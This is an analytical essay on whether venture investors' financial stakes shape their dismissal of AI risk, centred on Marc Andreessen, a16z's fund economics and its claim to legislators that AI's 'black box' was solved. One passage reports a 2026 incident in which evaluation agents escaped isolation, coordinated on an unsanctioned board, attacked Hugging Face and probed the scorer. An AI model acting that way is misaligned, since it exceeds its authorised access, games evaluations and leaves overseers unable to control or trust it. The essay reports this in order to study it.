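# Commercial stakes and the dismissal of AI risk by technology companies and venture investors

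## What counts as a stake, and how to tell whether it shapes a view

Governments have argued since 2023 over how far to regulate artificial intelligence, and much of the argument is about how dangerous the technology is. Some researchers and company heads warn of catastrophic risk, the possibility that people misuse AI or lose control of it and it causes mass death, comparable damage or, in the extreme case, human extinction. Others take the dismissive view that severe risks are negligible, speculative or already under control, so governments need little or no new regulation. Several of its best-known proponents invest in AI companies or run them. What should a listener conclude when an investor in AI says that AI is safe?

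A stake here means money, equity or business prospects that depend on how governments regulate AI or how the public sees it. Venture funds buy shares in young companies and profit if those companies grow, so a rule that slows start-ups costs them money. Companies that release open weights publish a model's trained parameters, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and they cannot recall it afterwards. A law that held these companies liable for what others do with the model could make release too risky. Chip makers sell the hardware used to train and run models, so they lose sales if governments limit how much computing power a developer may use or which countries may buy the chips.

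A commercial stake can also favour strict regulation. A developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can pay for lawyers and safety staff that a small rival can't, so it might benefit from a strict licensing law. People who distrust warnings about AI often suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, for example by keeping competitors out. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts the AI industry with the cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. The tobacco industry sowed doubt about a danger, while the AI industry, on his account, "floods the zone with potential future risks". The direction of a stake therefore has to be worked out for each speaker, and a listener who discounts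 optimists because they own shares should be ready to discount pessimists for the same reason.

### An early version of the charge

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, made the opposite comparison, likening AI developers to the tobacco companies. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, was surveying the reasons people give for not worrying about AI and the causes he saw behind them. He drew in part on Baum's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), which distinguishes scepticism that seeks understanding from scepticism with some other motive. His list of causes includes lack of expertise, expertise in the wrong field, ignorance of the literature and, last, conflict of interest. He argued that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very hard to accept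 that their product may be unsafe and may need outside review. They have reason to fear that a first concession will bring extra costs, a loss of competitiveness or eventually a moratorium. He cited the tobacco and oil industries as precedents, along with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

The claim about incentives seems plainly right, but the precedents support it less than they appear to. Researchers could already count the deaths from smoking, and the oil companies, as Yampolskiy puts it, knew better than what they said. He concedes that the evidence about superintelligent AI is weaker, since the systems do not exist and nobody can test them. An investor who doubts the danger may therefore be responding to real uncertainty. To his credit, Yampolskiy also acknowledges that safety researchers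 like him gain if their field flourishes, and he suggests that juries of scientists from other fields might judge particular claims.

His passage also conflates two accusations. The man Sinclair describes fails to understand, while the oil company understands and says otherwise. These failings leave different evidence, and it is also possible that nobody has failed at all.

### Three routes from stake to view

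A person's view and stake can also match because of selection. Someone may have believed since his student days that new technology nearly always does more good than harm. That makes him more likely than a worrier to start an AI fund, to get a job at one, and to find backers who share his outlook. His view and his stake now match, but the stake did not produce the view. If selection fully explains the match, his optimism should be on record from before he had money in AI, and it should continue after he sells his shares.

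Motivated belief is sincere belief that a person holds partly because it suits him. *Mindful Economics* (Benabou and Tirole, 2016) describes a trade-off, usually implicit, in which people hold certain beliefs partly because they value them, such as confidence in their own abilities or a sense of being moral. An investor has an obvious reason to value the belief that his investments do no harm. Researchers have difficulty separating motivated belief from selection, in which people choose the side they already agree with. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) does so by studying international debating competitions, which assign speakers to one side of a motion at random. The speakers' beliefs about the relevant facts still shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident that it was right. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor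 a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it may be larger for an investor who argues for his side for ten years, with a fortune at stake, than for someone who debates for an afternoon.

In strategic speech, a person says what serves his interest whether or not he believes it. One sign of this is that the message changes with the audience. Stock analysts at brokerage firms are a well-studied example. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, describe two strands of earlier research, one on analysts' often over-optimistic public recommendations, which generate trades from small investors, and one on the useful information analysts pass to a much smaller circle of fund managers they know. A strategic speaker should also be quick to change his message when his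 interest changes, since he doesn't have to change his mind first.

Private conduct is the best evidence of whether a speaker is sincere or strategic, and the 2008 financial crisis provided an unusually good test. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined whether the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had known that house prices would crash, as many people later assumed, by looking at what such people did with their own homes. It took a sample of mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, traced their house purchases and sales through public records, and compared them with two groups who had no inside knowledge: equity analysts who did not cover homebuilders, and lawyers outside real estate. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold, or at least not bought more, but during the boom these managers bought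 second homes and moved to more expensive ones. Their housing portfolios did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues note that they could not see the managers' whole finances, so some may have hedged elsewhere, and that even a perfectly rational reader of the evidence might have missed the bubble. Still, the result is evidence against the view that the managers were knowingly deceiving others. They had every incentive to be right about housing and better access to the facts than most people, yet they seem to have believed what it suited their industry for them to believe.

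The same test mostly won't work for AI investors, who could put their own money into the companies they call safe even if they privately expected a catastrophe. A banker who expected a housing crash could escape it by selling his house. An investor who expects an AI catastrophe gains no safety by selling his shares, because the catastrophe would reach him anyway, and until then the shares may do very well. Since his portfolio only shows what he thinks about profits, evidence of what he thinks about danger has to come from his private messages, what he tells different audiences, and whether his statements change when his interests do.

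The routes can also combine in one person. A fund may hire someone for his optimism, years of giving speeches may strengthen it, and he may still be slightly dishonest in front of a legislature.

### What a motive does and doesn't show

Showing that money shaped an investor's view does not show that the view is false. Logicians call rejecting a claim because of its origin, instead of testing it, the genetic fallacy. A related fallacy is the circumstantial ad hominem, which alleges that a person's position is supported by self-interest and not by good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who commission studies showing that their pollution is within legal limits. Such studies are self-serving but may still be sound.

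The origin of a belief can still be relevant to whether it is true. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) argues that if a belief came from a process that usually gets things right, such as looking at a cat on a mat in good light, its origin is a good reason to think it true. But an unreliable origin is not a reason to think a belief false. Wishful thinking is unreliable in the way a magic eight-ball is, because its answers have no connection with the facts and so are sometimes right. To argue from a belief's origin to its falsehood, one would need an "anti-reliable" process, one that goes wrong much more often than it goes right, and Klement sees little reason to think wishful thinking is like that. Discovering a speaker's motive therefore removes whatever support the speaker's word had given to the claim, which leaves the listener as confident in it as he was before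 the speaker spoke.

A speaker's financial stake hardly matters when he gives an argument or points to data, because the listener can examine those. It matters more when he offers only his assurance. The listener is then trusting that he would have said something different if the facts were different, and the stake is a reason to doubt that.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous. A speaker with a stake in the system will call it safe with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.80 if it is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 of them dangerous, he will call 855 of the safe ones and 80 of the dangerous ones safe. About 8.6% of the systems he calls safe (80 of 935) are therefore dangerous, so his assurance lowers the listener's estimate only from 10% to 8.6%. A speaker without a stake, who says "safe" with probability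 0.90 if the system is safe and 0.30 if it is dangerous, would lower it to about 3.6%.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if safe | Chance of saying it if dangerous | Listener's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested: "safe" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 8.6% |
| Disinterested: "safe" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.6% |
| Interested: "dangerous" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 31% |
| Disinterested: "dangerous" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 44% |

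The listener's estimate of danger depends on the ratio between the two chances in each row. A magic eight-ball has equal chances, so it leaves the estimate at 10%. Reassurance would raise it above 10% only if the speaker called dangerous systems safe more often than safe ones, which is Klement's anti-reliable case.

A warning from the interested speaker changes the listener's estimate much more than his reassurance does, because it triples the estimate. On these figures, the disinterested speaker's warning moves the listener even more, so an admission against interest is not the best evidence there is, as people often assume. This result depends on how rarely the interested speaker raises a false alarm. If he did so for 1% of safe systems instead of 5%, his warning would raise the estimate to about 69%. The same reasoning applies to people who profit from alarm. A warning from someone who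 would call 95% of dangerous systems dangerous, but also 80% of safe ones, raises the listener's estimate only to about 12%.

The number of speakers can also mislead. If ten interested speakers gave independent reassurances, the small effects would add up and lower the 10% to about 2%. But ten investors who hold the same kind of shares, read the same people and have the same reasons to be cheerful are not independent, and the tenth may add almost nothing to the first. This holds even if selection explains all of their views and every one of them is sincere, because a fund that hires only optimists will produce optimistic statements whatever the facts are.

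### Five tests

Nobody knows the real probabilities for any real investor, but one can look in the record for signs of how far a person's statements depend on the facts and how far on the stake. The following questions seem the most useful, though none of them settles a case alone.

1. Did the view come before the stake? Dated statements can answer this, and a clear record of earlier optimism is the best defence a speaker can have against the charge that he was bought. It is less decisive for people who have spent their whole working lives in technology, because for them there may be no "before".

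2. Did the view move when the stake moved? A person may sell his shares, change employer or switch to a different business model. If selection explains his view, it should stay put. A strategic speaker should turn quickly, and a motivated believer more slowly, probably with new reasons that he finds persuasive. The trouble is that the stake and the evidence can move together. When a company's models become much more capable, the company has more to lose from giving them away, and the models may also be more dangerous to give away. A change of policy at that moment fits either explanation.

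3. Do people with the same evidence and other stakes disagree? This is the logic of the comparison groups in the housing study. If people with nothing to gain hold the dismissive view just as often, the stake isn't needed to explain it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, mentions two people who have questioned the attention given to existential risk: Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of that preoccupation from outside the company. One pair proves little, but it does show that a person can reach such a view without Meta's interests. Surveys of researchers allow a broader comparison.

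4. Do factual errors run one way, and do they stay uncorrected? Nobody can check today whether AI will cause a disaster in twenty years. Other claims are open to checking now, such as what a bill would require, or what researchers have achieved in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it gives. Everyone gets some of these wrong. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the speaker's interest, five errors in a row that all helped it would come up by chance about once in 32 times. (The sum assumes a fair sample, and opponents who collect a person's errors rarely collect the ones that favour their own side.) What the speaker does after a public correction says more. If he repeats the claim unchanged, he either does not care whether it is true or has avoided finding out. Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and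 Misbeliefs*, counts aversion to information and selective attention among the telltale signs of self-deception.

5. Does the view respond to new evidence? Motivated beliefs, according to Bénabou, resist evidence but respond to costs, benefits and stakes. The most incriminating pattern is therefore a view that sits still while the evidence changes and then shifts when the money does. A stubborn view is weaker grounds for suspicion when the stake has not changed either, because a person who started out very confident, for good reasons, should not move far on one new result. It helps if he said in advance what would change his mind. The same goes for people who warn: if no run of good news could ever lower their estimate, their warnings tell a listener very little.

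A speaker can do badly on all five and still be right about AI, so the soundness of his argument has to be judged separately every time. One common objection is that people could always switch a dangerous system off. Whether that is true depends on whether the operators would notice the danger in time and could reach every running copy, no matter who raises the objection. Reaching every copy is doubtful for a model with open weights, since its developer cannot recall it. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has managed simply to turn off computer viruses, which are far less capable than the systems at issue. His reply, too, has to be judged apart from his motives. There is also a practical reason to look past the stake, which is that a listener who wants the strongest case against existential risk may have to get much of it from people who are paid, one way or another, to believe it. *Examining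 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found hardly any scholarly work that develops that case rigorously and systematically.

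## Marc Andreessen's case against AI fear, and how his fund earns money

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that opened the web to ordinary users, co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 started the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words that is probably the fullest dismissal of AI risk by anyone with a large stake in AI. He told the analyst Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*), so legislators were evidently among his intended readers.

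Andreessen begins the essay by arguing that intelligence has improved almost everything people care about and that AI will add to it. He predicts a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster growth, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will make better decisions. He then rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality, but accepts that it will help bad people do bad things.

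### Mathematics without wants

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will develop a motive to kill us a category error. He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, but AI has no such history because it is math and code, running on computers that people build, own and control. He says AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Andreessen is right that nobody should assume a machine has an animal's drives, but the researchers who worry about extinction mostly don't assume that. They worry about systems that choose actions according to how well they serve an objective, as a chess program does without being alive. Continuing to run, getting more computing power and avoiding interference all help with almost any objective, so a capable enough system might do these things without being asked. Researchers call this tendency instrumental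 convergence.

Few of the early replies spelled this out. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, another venture firm, mostly mocked the toaster passage and complained that Andreessen psychoanalysed his opponents. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the whole essay, did better, noticing that Andreessen gives the AI tutor infinite compassion in the opening pages but describes AI as only code a few pages later. Andreessen could answer that a program can behave patiently without feeling patience. That seems correct, but a program can also behave as if it had a goal without wanting anything, and the damage would come from the behaviour.

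In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier. Nothing in the incident suggests that the agents wanted to kill anyone. But it is strong evidence against inferring that people control AI because they own it, since the owners learned what their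 agents had done only afterwards. Control depends on seeing what a system is doing, so it also matters that Andreessen's firm told legislators that developers had solved AI's "black box" problem.

### A claim that nobody can test

Andreessen also objects to the method of people who warn about AI. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

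Andreessen's objection that warnings about AI can't be tested is stronger than his argument about toasters. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will end the world, and some warnings are so vague that any outcome would fit them. But his own forecast that AI will save the world is hardly easier to test, and a claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. It would be sensible for both sides to break their forecasts into parts that can be checked, such as whether AI systems take harmful steps that nobody requested and whether their operators notice in time. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against the optimists on both questions. It doesn't show whether such behaviour would lead to catastrophe as systems improve, which remains a matter of judgement.

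Andreessen calls the fear unscientific, then turns to the motives of the fearful. He says that some exaggerate the danger to make their own work seem important, that some are paid to be "doomers", and that the movement as a whole is a cult that expects the apocalypse. One reader, commenting under a reply by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, defended this approach by saying that you can't argue with a religious cult. But Andreessen had written earlier in the essay that attacking motives was not enough and that the arguments deserved a hearing on their merits. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but still thought that Andreessen had failed to give a rational response to the claim that it could.

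Andreessen accepts one fear about AI, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, and he names bioweapons among the possible uses. Misuse is a form of catastrophic risk, so here his disagreement with people who warn about AI is more about the remedy than the danger. He would rely on existing criminal law and on governments and companies working together to use AI for defence. Punishing someone who has released a pathogen comes too late for the victims, so his approach depends mostly on defence. Defence may keep up with attacks in computer security, where a company can send out a patch within hours, but getting a new vaccine to a population takes months.

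Andreessen adds that trying to restrict AI would be hopeless anyway, because it consists of mathematics and code and will be everywhere, "like air". That describes small models well, but frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can afford them, and a government could find those companies without the extreme enforcement he imagines. His description does apply to a frontier model once its developer has released the weights.

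### Delay and China

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The manifesto adds this moral charge against caution but gives no new argument that the risk is small. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of technology's social and economic harms.

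Delaying AI does real harm, and people who want a pause don't always count it. As a rough calculation, suppose mature AI could prevent 5% (an invented figure) of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then mean 3 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people now alive, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a year of extra safety work would lower it by more than that should want the delay, while Andreessen, who thinks there is practically no risk, has to think the delay would achieve nothing. Calling the delay "murder" doesn't help settle which of them is right. Also, not every rule would delay the benefits, because one that applied only to the largest new models would leave hospitals free to use existing ones.

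The essay's last argument is about China. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI because, he says, the Communist Party sees the technology as a means of controlling its population and intends to export it. He concludes that the West should build as fast as it can. Later events give him some support. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of frontier AI, China rejected the idea, according to a Rest of World headline that the podcaster Liron Shapira links in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. A country that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead.

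But the argument holds only if whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If they won't, winning the race brings the danger sooner. Two of his aims are also hard to reconcile. He wants no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever", but he also wants to stay ahead of China, whose laboratories can download American open weights as easily as anyone else. A government that took his fear of China seriously might well start by restricting those releases.

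### Baptists and bootleggers

In the essay's most influential passage, Andreessen describes the supporters of AI regulation as a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it closed the legal shops. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if government licences protected them from start-ups and open source. The Baptists give the bootleggers moral cover for the law they want. As a precedent, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and says the same banks grew much larger after it passed.

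The mechanism is plausible, and economists have found it elsewhere. Andreessen's banking example is weaker than he suggests, because banks can grow after a law they didn't want. He also stretches the term "bootlegger" when he says it probably applies to anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic". Jacobs followed Andreessen's link for universities and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

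The charge would be stronger against a company that asks for licences or rules with fixed compliance costs that its smaller rivals can't afford, and that opposes rules which would bind only itself. Internal messages in which executives treat the danger as a sales pitch would also support it, as would warnings that began only when cheaper competitors appeared. The charge weakens if the executives voiced the same fears before they had a company to protect, or if the company backs a law that exempts small developers. It also can't explain warnings from people who have left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who resigned from Google in 2023 and spoke freely afterwards, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

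In *AI #191*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes AI risk very seriously, recently criticised Anthropic after the leak of a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress. He described the draft as similar to but weaker than another bill, the FRONTIER Act. A company that warns in public and offers legislators a weaker law in private may well be acting in its own interest. But ordinary regulated companies ask for weaker laws, while a bootlegger in Andreessen's sense wants strict rules that keep others out. The draft would fit Andreessen's theory only if it were lenient on Anthropic and strict on its rivals.

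The analogy also applies to the campaign against regulation. Its Baptists include academics and students who sincerely want open models to study, and they provide cover for investors who would profit from the same policy. Andreessen never applies the test to himself, even though he gets paid more the more AI succeeds, which was Jacobs's final complaint.

### What the fund earns

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money, from pension funds, university endowments and rich families. It earns an annual management fee based on the size of the fund and keeps a share of the profits, called carried interest or carry. A hypothetical $1 billion fund that charges 2% a year for ten years would bring the firm $200 million in fees whether the investments do well or badly. If the fund returned $3 billion, the gain would be $2 billion, and a 20% carry would give the firm another $400 million.

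If regulation lowered the proceeds by 10%, to $2.7 billion, the gain would fall to $1.7 billion and the firm's carry would fall by 15%, to $340 million. The same 10% drop would reduce carry by a larger percentage in a less profitable fund.

| The fund returns | Carry | Carry after proceeds fall 10% | Carry lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.0 billion | $400 million | $340 million | 15% |
| $1.5 billion | $100 million | $70 million | 30% |
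| $1.1 billion | $20 million | nothing | 100% |

Carry also rewards risk, because the firm shares in gains but doesn't have to share in losses. If the same fund had an even chance of returning $6 billion or nothing, its average proceeds would still be $3 billion, but the average carry would rise from $400 million to $500 million. A fund manager may care as much as anyone about harm to people outside the fund, but that harm doesn't affect the manager's carry unless a court or a regulator intervenes.

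Andreessen Horowitz's real funds are much larger. The firm announced $7.2 billion of new funds in April 2024 and about $15 billion in January 2026. At the invented fund's rate of 2%, fees on the $15 billion alone would be $300 million a year. Because fees depend on the fund's size, the firm also gains when potential investors in its next fund feel confident about AI, years before anyone knows how the companies turned out.

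Andreessen Horowitz's financial interest in AI policy is less obvious than critics and admirers suggest. The firm led an early funding round for Mistral, a French company known for open weights. It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which keep their best models closed, and in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two laboratories founded by former OpenAI leaders. A licensing law that shut out newcomers could raise the value of the firm's OpenAI shares, so Andreessen argues against part of his own portfolio when he attacks such laws, which counts slightly in his favour. Still, nearly all of these companies would lose from a rule that slowed development or made developers liable for harm, so the firm has a much clearer stake in light regulation than in openness.

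The firm frames its public case around small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they consider essential to American technological supremacy. They have a sound point, because compliance costs of $2 million would take a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.02% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $10 billion. A law can avoid this problem by applying only to the largest developers, but the firm also fought California's SB 1047, whose sponsor aimed it at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, finds the "Little Tech" label hollow because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world. Masnick thinks the firm's founders mainly wanted access to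 power and resented the Biden administration for refusing to meet them.

*Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Andreessen in Spider's Web, cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call his firm first before they act on AI and that, according to a former official, its chief lobbyist has something close to a veto. The White House denies this. The firm and its founders have also put more than $115 million into the current election cycle.

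None of this means that money produced Andreessen's view. According to Spider's Web, he was saying in the 1990s that any child with a computer could do what Netscape had done, and in May 2026 he was still comparing AI to alchemy, as he had in his 2023 manifesto. Someone with that outlook was likely to end up investing in technology, so selection probably explains much of the link between his views and his investments. But he had money in technology in the 1990s too, so his earlier statements don't fully rule out financial influence. Other people with a stake in AI do take its risks seriously. *Why AI may not save the world*, by a private-equity investor who is "MASSIVELY bullish" on AI, criticizes Andreessen's treatment of the risks as simplistic. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, although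 Andreessen sits on Meta's board.

### Jobs, from 2023 to 2026

In recent years Andreessen has spoken a great deal about jobs, where evidence is available sooner than it is on extinction. In the 2023 essay he argued that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will". He said people who fear automation assume there is a fixed amount of work to do, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. In his account, machines lower costs, prices fall, and customers spend what they save on other things, which other people have to make. Workers who use the machines produce more, so employers compete for them and wages rise. If AI replaced all existing labour, he argued, prices would fall almost to zero and everyone would be rich. He repeated this last point in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny.

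Textbook economics supports most of this for past technologies. The manifesto extends it to AI using comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Andreessen takes this to guarantee high employment whatever machines can do. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the remaining work pays enough to live on. If a program can produce a design for $5 of computing, no employer will pay a designer much more than $5 for the same thing, unless programs are in short supply. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Fortune (2026) cites as a critic of the firm's case, thinks that artificial general intelligence would make labour "optional for the economy". Cheap goods do little for someone with no income, and cheaper software doesn't lower the price of land.

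In March 2026 Andreessen said that companies blaming layoffs on AI had hired far too many people and were using AI as a "silver bullet excuse", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*. He said AI could not have been the cause because "until December" it had not been good enough to do the jobs in question (Fortune, 2026). That is a proper factual argument, but if AI became good enough in December, it can't be ruled out as a cause of cuts that companies decided on afterwards. In April he nevertheless declared that "AI job loss" narratives were "all fake" and predicted a massive jobs boom, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site hostile to him.

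His partner David George (2026) made the firm's longer case in May in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, again starting from the lump-of-labour fallacy. The data so far mostly support their view. Fortune (2026) mentions a Census Bureau study that found modest changes, split nearly equally between increases and decreases in employment, and a Yale report that found a largely stable labour market. The exception is young workers. Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The firm replies that the same research found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers. An update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) put the gap for young workers at 19%, under a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". This evidence contradicts both "all fake" and the claim that AI has already caused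 mass unemployment.

Later in May, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Andreessen argued that bots make better workers than people. He said a human designer gets annoyed when the client changes his mind, while a bot apologises and tries again. It never gets drunk or sick and never "files HR complaints". He expected armies of these bots to start in programming and spread to writing, medicine and law.

According to Common Dreams, critics heard contempt for workers in these remarks. The site also contrasted them with Andreessen's claim in April that stories of job loss were fake. The two statements are compatible if cheaper work creates enough new demand. He gave a loose example, saying that programmers with AI agents were working longer hours than ever because they got so much done that they couldn't bear to stop. But programmers who already know how to direct twenty agents may not be typical, and he had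 just described a designer whom the client would rather not employ. Whether that designer finds other work at similar pay depends on how fast new demand appears and whether bots can meet it too. Andreessen may be right, but his view and the opposite one, which he called fake, are both forecasts.

The remarks also suit a firm that needs customers to believe that software can replace expensive staff, and voters to believe that nobody will suffer as a result. A purely strategic speaker would have kept those messages apart. Andreessen gave the first to one of the largest podcast audiences in the world, a month after giving the second, and apparently saw no conflict between them.

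## The claim to legislators that AI's "black box" had been solved

In early November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter to him. The firm wrote that people who want safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can see the logic behind the models' conclusions. It claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but didn't name the advancements.

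Andreessen and Horowitz both signed. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists among the other signatories Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and a dozen more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to kill everyone, so they have no reason to favor the firm, but other documents support most of their account. At least two of the signatories they name had stakes of their own. LeCun's employer was giving away open-weight models, and Carmack runs a start-up that aims to build artificial general intelligence.

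Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to the US Senate a month later. The bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine "Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023, and Casado submitted a statement to the one on risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, dated 6 December, Casado (2023) wrote that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". Another of the forums was on transparency and explainability, which suggests that the senators still considered the subject open.

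The firm also made the claim to the British Parliament, in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a single sentence for both the Biden letter and the British evidence, and they put the British evidence later. That is probably right, though the date is unclear. UK Parliament's web page for the inquiry, *Large language models*, gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for submissions, and if the firm met it, the Lords received the claim two months before Biden did. But the firm's evidence is number 114 in a series of at least 120, which may mean it arrived late. Somebody also seems to have adapted it from an American draft. Casado told the senators it was "not hyperbole to assert that America's AI leadership is crucial", and Andreessen Horowitz's *Written evidence on Large Language Models* has the same words about America, followed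 by a sentence about the UK's place as a technological beacon. The firm sent the evidence by the end of January 2024 at the latest, when the committee finished its report.

### Why the argument needed the sentence

Casado made the claim while defending open source. He argued that publishing code, though it might look dangerous, lets thousands or even millions of people search each line for flaws, which makes open software safer than closed software and heavy regulation unnecessary.

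This argument is reasonable for ordinary software, because people wrote the code and other people can read it. If a program sends a user's password to a stranger, a patient reader can find the line responsible. But a model's weights come from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and no one decides what any particular number should mean. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. Someone who read one every second would need more than 2,000 years to finish and would still understand very little about the model.

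So the argument for open source applies to open weights only if somebody can turn the numbers back into something a person can check. The claim that the black box had been solved implied that this was possible. All three versions also include the assertion that the advances ensure the "integrity" of open-source models. If outsiders really could find whatever was dangerous inside a model, a government would have less reason to examine models before release or to restrict their release.

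Even then, it would not have shown that open release was safe. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary open software can publish a fix that most users want to install, but people who download a model to misuse it don't want the fix. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) gives the example of Meta's first LLaMA model, which leaked onto the online forum 4chan. Users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks. Interpretability research would not have stopped them, because they didn't need to know how the model worked.

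The firm told the Lords, reasonably, that without open-source models academics could not take a meaningful part in developing large language models. The same is true of interpretability, since researchers outside the big companies can study the inside of a model only if they have its weights. Some of the best interpretability work has used open models. Letting more people work on the black box problem is a better argument for releasing models than claiming it has been solved, but it makes sense only if the problem is still unsolved.

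### What researchers could see in late 2023

A language model passes text through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, so that they could label them all and work out what the model was doing. But most of the neurons they looked at responded to a mix of unrelated things. A single neuron might respond to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

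In October 2023, a month before the letter to Biden, researchers at Anthropic published a way round this in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the outputs of 512 neurons in a small language model as a combination of about 4,000 "features", and then to rebuild the outputs from those features. The training penalised using many features at once, which encouraged features that each had a single meaning. Many were easy to understand, such as one that responded to Arabic script and another that responded to DNA sequences.

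This was real progress, and it is the most likely candidate for the firm's "recent advancements". But the model had one layer with 512 neurons. The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers with 28,672 comparable neurons in each, for a total of about 2.3 million, or roughly 4,500 times as many. Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on models that people used.

Researchers also couldn't learn from a label how the model combines thousands of features into an answer, only when a feature is active. The rebuilt outputs were only approximately right, so some of what the model was doing had no label. A researcher needs just one example to show that a model can do something dangerous, but to vouch for the model's "integrity", the researcher would have to know that nothing dangerous remains in the unlabeled parts, which a partial list of features can't show.

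### The field since then

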